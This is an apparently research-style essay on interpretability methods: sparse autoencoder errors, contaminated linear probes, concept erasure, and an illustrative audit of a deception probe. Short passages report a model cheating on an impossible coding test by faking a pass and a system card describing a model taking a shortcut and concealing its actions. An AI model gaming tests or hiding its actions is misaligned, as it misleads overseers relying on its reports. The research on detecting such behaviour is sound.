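Researchers tested how much Gemma-2-2B's performance depends on the reconstruction error, using the circuit method of Marks and colleagues, which treats the error at each layer as a component alongside the latents. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". When the researchers replaced the errors at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers, the score fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every component replaced by its average.

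They then restored some of the latents to their original values. Restoring the single most important one at layer 18, which seemed to represent plural subjects, had no effect. Restoring 25 latents at that layer raised the score to about 0.6, and including layer 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9. Restoring as few as three latents from layers 16 to 21 was enough for full recovery. So the errors had carried information that later latents needed. This fits the idea of features spread across layers, but ordinary features missing from the earlier dictionaries would produce the same result.

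The choice of layer could matter a great deal in a probing study. A confound might be hidden in the autoencoder's reconstruction error at one layer but be represented a few layers later by latents that a researcher can interpret and delete.

The same project trained probes directly on the error at layer 19. With logistic regression, probes on the whole activation did best. Probes on the error had seemed more accurate earlier, when the researchers used a gradient-based optimiser with default settings. The experiments therefore don't support the idea that a property is especially easy to find in the error. An accurate probe on the error also wouldn't prove that the latents lack the property, because the error and the latents can both carry it.

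### What dictionaries miss on a chessboard

For a board game, researchers know at least some of the properties that a complete decomposition should contain. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used small language models trained only on lists of moves from chess or Othello games. Linear probes can still read the board position from these models' activations. For chess, the properties to find were the 768 combinations of a piece type and a square, such as a white knight on f3.

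The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways:

- **Coverage** finds the single latent that best detects each property and averages these latents' F1 scores.
- **Board reconstruction** uses every latent that had been at least 95 percent precise for some property on 1,000 training games. It predicts a piece on a square if any latent for that property fires, and measures the F1 score on 1,000 new games.

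| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Part of the gap in coverage, 0.48 against 0.98, may come from splitting rather than lost information. Coverage allows only one latent per property, so it drops when an SAE splits "knight on f3" into several latents. Board reconstruction allows for splitting, and there the gap in chess is much smaller, at 0.13. Even that may overstate the loss, because the reconstruction rule ignores latents less than 95 percent precise, which together might identify the piece. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not capture all the information in the model's activations.

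The experiment gives another reason not to rely on the usual measures. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on sparsity and on how well the model predicted moves from the rebuilt activations, but the wider SAEs represented the board better.

Board games may be unusually hard for sparse methods because the model has to track every piece, and a full chessboard has 32. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionary features in an Othello model are far denser than in language models. In some late layers, the average number of active features was close to the model's 128 dimensions. So although the chess result is good evidence that a dictionary can miss properties that probes detect easily, it is a poor guide to how many such properties dictionaries miss in ordinary text.

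### Errors along a chain of steps

Small errors at each layer can add up to a large one when researchers try to trace a whole computation. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs. These transcoders take the activation at one layer and use sparse features to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. The researchers then drew a graph of how features influence one another on a given prompt, with error terms for what the transcoders failed to predict.

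According to the blog post *cross layer transcoders attribution graphs circuit tracing*, a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. Its replacement score, which is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that pass only through features, was 0.61. The other 39 percent passed through at least one error term. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the score was 0.37.

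Longer paths probably explain much of the difference between the two designs. The average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If a fifth of the influence at every step came from error terms, 60 percent of 2.3-step paths would avoid them, but only 44 percent of 3.7-step paths would.

This problem arises when a researcher asks where a probe's features came from, or whether the model uses them later. It doesn't affect a probe at a single layer, because splitting the probe's score takes only one step. Unusual inputs make the problem worse. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

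### Small components with large effects

Variance is also a poor guide to what matters for the model's behavior. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions harms a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work found no such difference when it compared the reconstructions with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. A possible explanation is that random changes mostly fall in directions that have little effect on the model's output, while an SAE's errors fall in directions that affect it more.

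Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful directions. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), an SAE with 8,192 latents left only 3.2 percent of the variance unexplained. The researchers built steering directions from the latents of 15 dictionaries and used them to restore a readout that had collapsed. All 15 directions did better than random ones of the same length, but on average they did worse than a simple difference of means. Results also varied so much between random seeds that testing a single dictionary would have provided little evidence.

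The clearest example comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns a direction to each token (a word or word piece) in the model's vocabulary, based on how changes to an activation affect the chance that the model will produce that token, now or later. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers took the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into its best approximation from 16 of the vocabulary directions and a remainder. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

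To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. While the model was working, they swapped the concept it had chosen for another from the same category. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped only the small part, and in 5 percent when they swapped the large part. The effect of swapping the large part disappeared when the researchers held the model's activity along the relevant vocabulary directions at its original level.

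The researchers rescaled both parts to the same size. The small part was originally only about a quarter as long as the large one, so the 59 and 5 percent compare the effects of equally large changes rather than the effects of the parts at their natural sizes. The vocabulary directions were also chosen for their effect on the model's written output, which is what the test measured. The large part may matter for other things, such as grammar or processing that never appears in the model's words.

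The experiment didn't use an SAE, but the same imbalance could affect one. An SAE that rebuilt the large part perfectly and missed the small one would explain about 93 percent of the concept vector's variance, yet it would leave out most of what determines the model's answer. A linear probe could be accurate using either part. Neither its accuracy nor the SAE's explained variance would show which part it uses, so a researcher would have to look at the probe's direction.

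## What partial controls remove and what they leave

Many researchers who worry about contamination test for particular sources of it, such as word identity or gender, instead of decomposing the activation. This takes far less work than training a dictionary that may turn out to be wrong or incomplete. Each test is a partial control, because it removes or holds fixed some sources of contamination and leaves the rest. Whether a study needs a full decomposition depends on what its controls can detect and how much the researcher wants to conclude.

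### Random labels and untrained models

A probe may score well because it memorised its training labels. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real labels and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real labels may just reflect a greater capacity to memorise.

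Selectivity shows very little about contamination. In the three-direction example, the probe a1 gives feature 2 a weight of 0.6, yet it would look highly selective because a linear probe in two dimensions can't memorise random labels for thousands of words. A probe that detected only feature 3 would look just as selective if feature 3 happened to match the real labels. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore concludes too much when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

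Control tasks are also an imperfect test of memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can do well on a control task by returning the label each word had in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

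The choice of baseline can decide whether a result counts as a finding. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) compared a probe with two baselines, probes trained on shuffled labels and randomly drawn directions. At layers 23 and 25, the probe beat the shuffled-label baseline but not the random directions, so the paper doesn't treat the result as signal. In the same study, a linear direction could almost perfectly separate two sets of texts that differed only in wording.

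Probing an untrained copy of the model shows how much a probe can get from the input and the architecture alone. This baseline would have shown that the chess probes for castling rights didn't depend on anything the model had learned. It would not reveal that a probe meant to detect politicians instead detects political content in general, because training makes both features easier to detect.

### Information beyond a named baseline

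Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from the probe's score, but this can hide what the representation adds. Suppose a representation contains the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on it would do worse than one on plain word embeddings, and the difference would be negative. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead train one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B together with the activation:

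gain = performance(B and h) − performance(B alone)

In RoBERTa, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information faded in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word embeddings faded.

In the three-direction example, let B be the value of feature 2. No linear probe on h alone can isolate feature 1, but a probe given both B and h can compute a1·h − 0.6B, which equals f1. This requires the researcher to know B for every example. The result also applies only to the new probe, and the original probe may still depend on feature 2.

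In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) control for several features at once by running the probe backwards. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that reconstructs the activation from sets of known features, such as speech sounds, speaker identity, syntax and word embeddings. They then drop one set and refit the regression. The remaining sets can still explain the variance they share with the dropped one, so the increase in unexplained variance measures only what the dropped set adds.

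Dropping a feature from a regression and measuring the rise in unexplained variance can give sharply different results from ordinary probes. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy (averaged over classes) and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but dropping the speech sounds from the regression raised the unexplained variance more than dropping the speaker did. In the text model BERT, dropping syntax raised the unexplained variance even with word embeddings still included, so the syntactic information there isn't just word identity.

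But each word in this experiment had the same embedding in every sentence, so no feature set covered how a word's meaning changes with context. The share of variance attributed to syntax may include some of that effect. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the features they included. Like reverse predictivity, the method measures shares of the activation's variance, but a probe may depend on a feature with a very small share.

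### Matched examples

A researcher can also choose training texts in which the confound doesn't vary with the label. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) argues that earlier studies of emotion in language models all used texts with explicit emotion words, so their "emotion circuits" may only have detected words such as "devastated". Matched texts without such words would rule out this explanation.

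Like rebalancing, matching deals with features that occur together but not with overlapping directions.

Matching training texts too closely can also cause a probe to fail. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared probes from earlier work, and most had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 on its main test. The only two that failed had been trained on minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ as little as possible, possibly because a probe can succeed in training on such pairs by detecting the few words that differ.

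*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) adds that a probe's performance depends on the number of training examples and on the share of texts that contain any evidence of the property. A gender probe may therefore do well on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" but fail on ordinary text, where many sentences don't reveal anyone's gender. Too little data can also keep a new probe from finding a confound that remains after a control, which weakens the common argument that a confound is gone when a new probe can't find it.

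### Projecting out a known direction

If u is the confound's direction, with length 1, a researcher can remove it from the probe:

w′ = w − (w·u)u

The new probe is orthogonal to u. Removing u from the activations and keeping the old probe gives the same scores.

In the three-direction example, projecting a2 out of w = a1 gives (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

| Probe | Weight on feature 1 (target) | Weight on feature 2 | Weight on feature 3 |
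|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 | −0.48 |

The new probe ignores feature 2, but it responds 36 percent less to the target and now responds to feature 3, which the original probe ignored. When features 1 and 3 are both active at value 1, the score drops from 1 with the original probe to 0.16 with the new one. A researcher who tested the new probe only for feature 2 would conclude that the control had worked. Retraining on the projected activations wouldn't help, because they have only one dimension left, so every probe on it is a multiple of (0.64, −0.48).

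Using only two dimensions exaggerates the effect on feature 3. Projection changes the weight on each feature j by −(w·u)(u·a_j). In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, so the same projection would change the weight on an unrelated feature by only about 0.01. Features related to the confound are a bigger concern because they may overlap with it much more.

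The target's loss of signal depends only on the overlap between a1 and a2, so adding dimensions doesn't reduce it. The probe's length falls from 1 to 0.8, which reduces the combined cross-talk from unrelated features by 20 percent. The signal falls by 36 percent, so this cross-talk rises by 25 percent relative to the signal.

Projecting out m named directions makes the probe orthogonal to them. It provides no evidence about the probe's weight on any other feature, and it can change that weight.

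The calculation also assumes that the researcher knows a2. Researchers usually have to estimate the confound's direction with a second probe, which can also be contaminated. Kumar and colleagues prove that projecting out a contaminated estimate can spoil a clean probe. Suppose profession has the direction (1, 0), gender has the direction (0, 1), and the profession probe is (1, 0). If the two properties are correlated in the training data, the gender probe may weight them equally and point along (0.71, 0.71). Projecting this direction out turns the profession probe into (0.5, −0.5), which responds to gender as strongly as to profession.

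When a researcher removes the direction a gender probe has found, the profession probe's accuracy drops, and the researcher might take the drop as evidence that the profession probe had relied on gender. Iterative null-space projection, a common method, repeats this step with new gender probes. Kumar and colleagues found on four datasets that the method removed more information about the main task as the correlation between the two labels rose, until the main classifier was guessing at random.

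### Erasing a concept

Later methods don't need a second probe. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a concept is undetectable to linear classifiers if and only if every class has the same average activation. It makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) expresses the same condition as zero covariance between the activations and the concept.

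Covariance depends on the dataset as well as on the feature directions. Suppose that all three features have variance 1, features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5, and feature 3 is uncorrelated with both. The covariance between the activation and feature 2 is then a2 + 0.5 a1 = (1.1, 0.8), and erasure removes that direction. Every linear probe on what is left is a multiple of (1, −1.375), whose score is

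f1 − 0.5 f2 − 1.375 f3

This score is uncorrelated with feature 2 because two effects cancel. Feature 2 lowers the score directly, but it also tends to occur with feature 1, which raises it. On new data where features 1 and 2 are independent, the score would be negatively correlated with feature 2. So the erasure removed the correlation, but the probe's score still depends on feature 2.

The erased direction also contained part of a1. The best linear probe explained 89 percent of the variance in feature 1 before erasure and 21 percent after. The loss is so large partly because erasing one direction removes half of a two-dimensional space.

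To limit such losses, Holstege and colleagues propose SPLICE, a method that erases the concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and the target label unchanged. But they prove that if a researcher retrains a linear probe without a penalty on its weights, every method that removes the same directions gives the same predictions. SPLICE can therefore make a difference only if the probe stays fixed or is retrained with such a penalty. In this example, SPLICE can't remove the weight on feature 3 because only one dimension is left.

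### Reading only a probe's top latents

Researchers sometimes quickly check a probe by passing its direction through an SAE's encoder and reading the most active latents. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines why this can mislead. One problem is that latents can't be negative. Suppose the encoder rows are a1, a2 and a3, with no biases. For the projected probe (0.64, −0.48), the encoder outputs are 0.64, 0 and −0.48, and ReLU sets the last one to zero. The probe then appears to detect only feature 1, although the projection has given it a weight on feature 3.

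Ranking latents by the absolute value of w·d_i would reveal the −0.48. But a short list of the top latents can reveal one confound without ruling out others, because it omits latents that have small weights but fire often, and it can miss a confound that another latent has absorbed.

### Testing on a held-out condition

Conditional probing, matching, projection and erasure require the researcher to name the confound in advance, but testing on a held-out condition does not. The researcher trains the probe without any examples from one condition, such as one type of prompt, then tests it on those examples. If the probe relies on anything that no longer predicts the label in that condition, its score drops.

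The 2026 forum post *Emotion steering moves cheat* shows how large the drop can be. It gave Gemma-2-2B an impossible coding test and a way to cheat, such as setting a variable that faked a pass. The 17 conditions varied in the way to cheat and the amount of steering along emotion directions. The post then trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would cheat.

| What the test set contained | AUC |
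|---|---|
| Random examples | 0.80–0.90 |
| One of three sources of examples | 0.71–0.82 |
| A condition left out of training | 0.49–0.52 |

The cheating rate ranged from 0 to 56 percent across conditions, so a probe could do well on random examples just by detecting the condition. This explanation works only if the post's first test mixed examples from several conditions, although the post calls that test "within-cell". Probes for how the model talked about the task transferred to new conditions with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.80, so the differences between conditions did not prevent all probes from transferring.

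This is weak evidence on its own. It comes from one small model, the two AI judges agreed only moderately on which responses cheated, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post. But it fits the lie detector results in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, where nearly all the earlier probes did worse than chance on a test in which compliance is the confounder.

Passing confounder tests is less informative than failing them. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier lie detectors was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's tests, but in another condition it mostly ranked the answers backwards, with an AUC of 0.171.

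### Anthropic's emotion vectors

A study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026, combined several partial controls. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated its procedure on Gemma-2-27B:

1. Have Claude write 12 stories for each of 171 emotions on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all.
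2. Average the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onward, then over all stories for one emotion, and subtract the average for all emotions.
3. Run the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and find the leading principal components that together explain half the variance of its activations.
4. Project those components out of every emotion vector.

Every emotion has stories on the same topics, so the topic can't easily distinguish one emotion from another. None of the 300 stories Hollowell checked named its own emotion, which partly answers Keeman's objection. The projection removes whatever varies most in neutral dialogue, and on Gemma it removed 18 percent of the vectors' variance. It may not remove something that varies mainly in emotional stories, such as descriptions of racing hearts. It may also remove part of the emotion information the vectors are meant to capture.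 *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which tests the same kind of cleanup on emotion directions from other texts, warns that it may discard information relevant to sentiment.

Hollowell then used the cleaned vectors to score 25 million tokens of other text. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. In 36 cases it was the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which replaces a person's name in one of the text collections. Sixteen vectors for different kinds of fear peaked on many of the same passages, and Hollowell compares them to a single racing-heart detector.

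Looking only at extreme scores explains some of this, since random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66 percent of the time. The passages around the vectors' peaks generally fitted the emotion, although most of those for "desperate" and "surprised" did not. So the vectors track emotional text, but their highest scores also depend on things that none of the controls targeted.

A baseline from the model's static token embeddings, taken before any layer has run, shows how much of the structure comes from the words alone. The main direction of variation among the emotion vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.48 in the embeddings. For arousal, meaning how intense or activated an emotion is, the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.18 in the embeddings, so most of that structure came from the model's layers.

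Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that emotion vectors can't detect anything orthogonal to all 171 of them. This would be true even if the vectors were perfectly clean. The vectors are differences from their common average, so they span at most 170 of the 4,608 dimensions in Gemma-2-27B's activations.

Peiris suggests that the model may represent situations, such as running out of options or being monitored, and that emotion vectors respond because people describe such situations in emotional language. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a "desperation" vector whose activation rose while the model was failing at a task and dropped once the model found a shortcut. The drop could reflect an emotion or just the changed situation. For episodes where the model concealed its actions, the card reports active SAE latents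 for concealment and strategic manipulation but doesn't report emotion scores.

Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to those episodes. If their scores stayed flat while the latents were active, the vectors would be missing what mattered there. The published numbers don't settle this. An SAE latent for unsafe code had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with its ten nearest emotion vectors, but all 171 vectors together could capture much more of the latent than any one of them.

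### When a partial control is enough

Many studies need only a narrow conclusion. If the claim is that a probe for professions doesn't depend on gender, the researcher can check whether the score changes between texts that differ only in gender. If it doesn't, the claim holds for texts of that kind, whatever else the probe responds to. By this standard, the projected probe (0.64, −0.48) succeeds because it ignores feature 2. Its weight on feature 3 matters only if the researcher also claims that the probe measures feature 1. Similarly, Shen and colleagues didn't need to list everything in the activation to answer the specific doubt that syntax is just word identity.

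Partial controls are also enough to reject a probe. If a lie detector's AUC is below chance on a confounder test, researchers can conclude without a dictionary that it is detecting something other than lies. According to Hollowell, Anthropic's emotion study included a second probe, a logistic regression for a character's lasting emotional state. The probe's highest-scoring passages had little emotional content and its scores on natural documents were very low, so the researchers concluded that it had overfitted.

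A researcher might show that a deception probe doesn't depend on text likelihood, topic or compliance, but the probe could still depend on a feature nobody has tested. To support the broader claim that the probe responds only to deception, the researcher needs evidence about every other feature in the activation.

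## What a full decomposition would require

That evidence would have to come from a full decomposition, which assigns all of an activation, up to a stated tolerance, to identified features. A probing study doesn't have to account for the whole activation, because only the part along the probe's direction affects the score. But the researcher has to account for that part on every kind of text the conclusion covers.

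### Requirements that a study can test

The reconstruction error has to contribute little to the score. This is the easiest requirement to check, since a researcher can compute the error's contribution, w·e, on every text. The check should cover each source of data separately, because DeepMind's SAE seemed to keep nearly everything the harmful-intent probe needed until the data changed. The contribution could also average zero and still push many texts across the threshold, so a stricter test counts the texts whose predictions change when w·e is left out.

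Independently trained SAEs must also give consistent results about what the probe uses. Individual latents often differ between training runs, so it is fairer to compare groups of latents. The researcher trains several SAEs with different seeds and widths, selects the gender latents in each by the same rule, and compares the group's total contribution on each text. Consistent results rule out an accident of one training run, but all the SAEs could still share a mistake, such as merging two features that rarely occurred apart in their training text. Varying the training text and L0 as well helps to detect such mistakes.

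A latent should be active whenever its feature is present. To test this, the researcher collects texts that contain the feature, without using the SAE to find them, then runs the encoder and counts how often the latent fails to fire. The texts should include unusual cases, since a "female" latent that fires on every "she" may not fire on "actress".

Interventions should have the effects predicted from the latents, but one common intervention can't test this. If a researcher subtracts a latent's contribution from h and scores the result, the score drops by exactly z_i (w·d_i) whatever the latent represents, so even a random dictionary would pass. An informative test changes something earlier, such as the text, and compares the change in the score with the predicted one. If the claim is about the model's behavior, the researcher has to state what should change and then edit latents while the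 model runs.

Some features need more than one direction or more than one layer. When a property lies on a curve, the latents may fit some of its values and miss others. Plotting w·e, the dot product of the probe direction and the SAE's error, against the property's value can show which values they miss. When a feature builds up over several layers, the researcher can try to predict w·e at the probe's layer from the latents of an SAE a few layers later. If a later gender latent predicts it well, the error probably contains information about gender that the earlier SAE had no latent for.

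### An audit of a deception probe

Suppose a team has a probe for deception and an SAE for the same layer. On familiar texts, deceptive ones score 4.0 higher on average than honest ones. On texts from a new source, the gap is 2.0. The team calculates how much each latent and the reconstruction error contribute to each gap, then adds up related latents:

| Part of the gap | Familiar texts | New texts |
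|---|---|---|
| Latents for deception | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Latents for role-play | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Latents that nobody could describe | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The error term grew from 0.6 on familiar texts to 0.8 on the new ones while the total gap halved, so its share of the gap rose from 15 to 40 percent. A team that checked only familiar texts would have underestimated that share for the new texts.

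The team then repeats the calculation with two more SAEs trained from different seeds. On familiar texts, the deception latents contribute 1.8, 1.7 and 1.4 in the three SAEs, and the role-play latents contribute 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3. Counting only the smallest figure for each group leaves 2.5 of the 4.0.

Next, the team removes the role-play framing from the deceptive texts but keeps the lies. The role-play latents' contribution drops by the full 1.2, but the average score drops by only 0.8. Because the terms add up to the score, the other terms must have risen by a total of 0.4. This could happen if the role-play latents had absorbed part of the deception feature, whose own latents become active once the framing is gone. When the team instead replaces the lies with true statements, the drop predicted from the deception latents is 1.8, but the score drops by 1.2. Together, the two edits confirm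 2.0 of the gap.

On the new texts, the smallest figures across the three SAEs add up to 0.8. Replacing the lies there lowers the score by 0.6, and the role-play contribution is too small to test. The shares of each gap are:

| Share of the gap | Familiar texts (%) | New texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to latents with a description | 75 | 50 |
| Assigned in all three SAEs | 63 | 40 |
| Confirmed by editing texts | 50 | 30 |
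| Unassigned | 25 | 50 |

Adding up the effects of the two edits assumes that they don't interact, which the team could check by making both edits at once. The team should also paraphrase some texts without changing their content, to see whether rewriting alone shifts the score.

The audit shows that role-play contaminates the probe, because removing it lowered the score while the lies stayed the same. That conclusion needed only one edit, which the SAE helped the team choose. The team can't conclude that the rest of the score comes from deception, because half of the gap on new texts is unexplained and a single unlisted feature could account for that entire half.

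### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, which help show how much a probe, an SAE probe or an ablation study can establish.

| Level | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from h better than a stated predictor that doesn't use h |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance |
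| Identification | The recovered directions are the true ones, apart from their order, sign and scale |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the rebuilt activation replaces h |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the model's behavior through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts the effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

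A probe that beats a sensible baseline on held-out data shows that a feature is represented. A good AUC is not enough to show that the feature is accessible, because accessibility concerns recovering the feature's value. When two features shared one dimension in the earlier case, a linear readout classified almost perfectly but explained only half of the variance in the feature's value.

A probe on SAE latents can establish the same two levels. The SAE's nonlinear encoder may make more features accessible, but good probe accuracy doesn't identify those features' directions. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with fixed random decoder directions did almost as well as trained ones when the probe used a single latent.

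An ablation study provides evidence of causal deployment. The latents that Tiwari and colleagues deleted clearly affect the model's answers, though it is less certain that they do so by representing truth. A claim at one level does not necessarily imply the claims below it, and deleting a latent that matches no single feature can still change a model's behavior.

To claim that a probe responds only to deception, a researcher must identify every feature that noticeably affects its score. The researcher needs to show causal deployment only if they also claim that the model uses what the probe detects. The text edits in the audit are a small test of faithfulness, because the SAE was not fitted to their results. However, they test an explanation of the probe's score, not of the model's computation.

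### Whether the network has preferred directions

Identification makes sense only if the network has particular directions to find. Identifiability theory gives conditions under which data determine a dictionary, but it assumes that sparse features generated the activations. In June 2026, researchers reported a way to look for special directions in how a network responds to small disturbances.

If a network computes with overlapping features, each active feature causes some cross-talk along the others' directions. Later layers have to suppress this cross-talk while preserving the real signals, so they should respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equal push along a mixture of several. The researchers call this feature-specific error correction.

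They rotated activations at an early layer toward a chosen direction, kept their length the same, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect. The researchers recorded how large a push it took for the change to pass a threshold, for each of two directions alone and for mixtures of the two. Let x and y be the amounts of push along the two directions at the threshold, each divided by the amount needed along that direction alone. The results fitted the curve

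x^p + y^p = 1

If p = 2, only the size of the push matters. If p is larger, a mixture of the two directions needs a larger push than either direction alone. For an even mixture, the push must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large.

| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Average p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE decoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
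| Directions chosen for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The matched prompts differed in one concept, as in "He ran home" and "She ran home". An even mixture of two directions from these prompts needed a push about 6 percent larger, and a mixture of two SAE directions needed one about 4 percent larger. Both effects are small but consistent, and the matched-prompt result held in six language models. In a toy model with known features, p fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated the tested directions away from the true ones.

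This is evidence that some directions are special to the network and that some SAE latents lie near them. It doesn't cover the rare features that SAEs are most likely to miss, because the researchers tested only the 33 most active latents of one SAE. It also doesn't favor SAEs over supervised methods, since differences of means had a p at least as high. A high p doesn't prove that a particular latent is a feature, because when the researchers searched for directions with the highest p, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

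Researchers can work out the whole decomposition of a small enough network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, about two of which were active at a time. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well.

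The trained network gives each input its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron takes part in 10 to 12 combinations. When the researchers moved one input's neuron values onto another input's combination of the same size, the network's strongest output was always the second input. So the network's units are these combinations rather than single neurons. But the particular choice of combinations mattered little. A simplified network did slightly better with combinations the researchers designed than with the trained ones. A network can therefore have a definite decomposition even if many others would have worked equally well.

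### Neurons as an alternative to learned features

Some researchers now argue that large networks don't need a learned dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, to architectural problems that overloaded its later layers, rather than to superposition, and argues that weak interpretability tools made those layers look worse. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

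Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. In GPT-2, 5,203 neurons were well explained, or 1.7 percent of the total. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the Qwen work good and important but warns against treating it as a jump from 1.7 percent to 90 percent, because the two figures aren't comparable. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

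Neurons would have one great advantage for explaining a probe's score. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can write the score exactly as

w·h = w·(embedding) + w·(attention outputs) + Σ n_j (w·o_j)

where n_j is the activation of neuron j and o_j is the direction it adds to the stream. There is no reconstruction error and no dictionary that could change with the random seed. The list is long, however. At layer 25 of a model with 4,096 dimensions, about 410,000 neurons have contributed to the score, and the attention outputs still need a decomposition of their own.

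It can also be clear what a neuron contributes without being clear what caused it to do so. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the Gospel writer. If that neuron raised a religious-text probe's score, we couldn't tell from the neuron's output alone which John was responsible.

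Another view is that the right units depend on the researcher's goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress with empirical feedback. A researcher who wants to remove gender from a probe can treat pronouns, names and titles as one unit, but has to separate them to find out why the probe fails on texts with titles.

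This view fits cases where a wider SAE splits one latent into several, since either level of detail may be useful. It is harder to apply to directions, because the evidence for error correction suggests that a network processes some directions differently from their mixtures, whatever a researcher's purpose. The purpose may therefore determine how to group a network's features, but not what the features are.

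### Decomposing the computation

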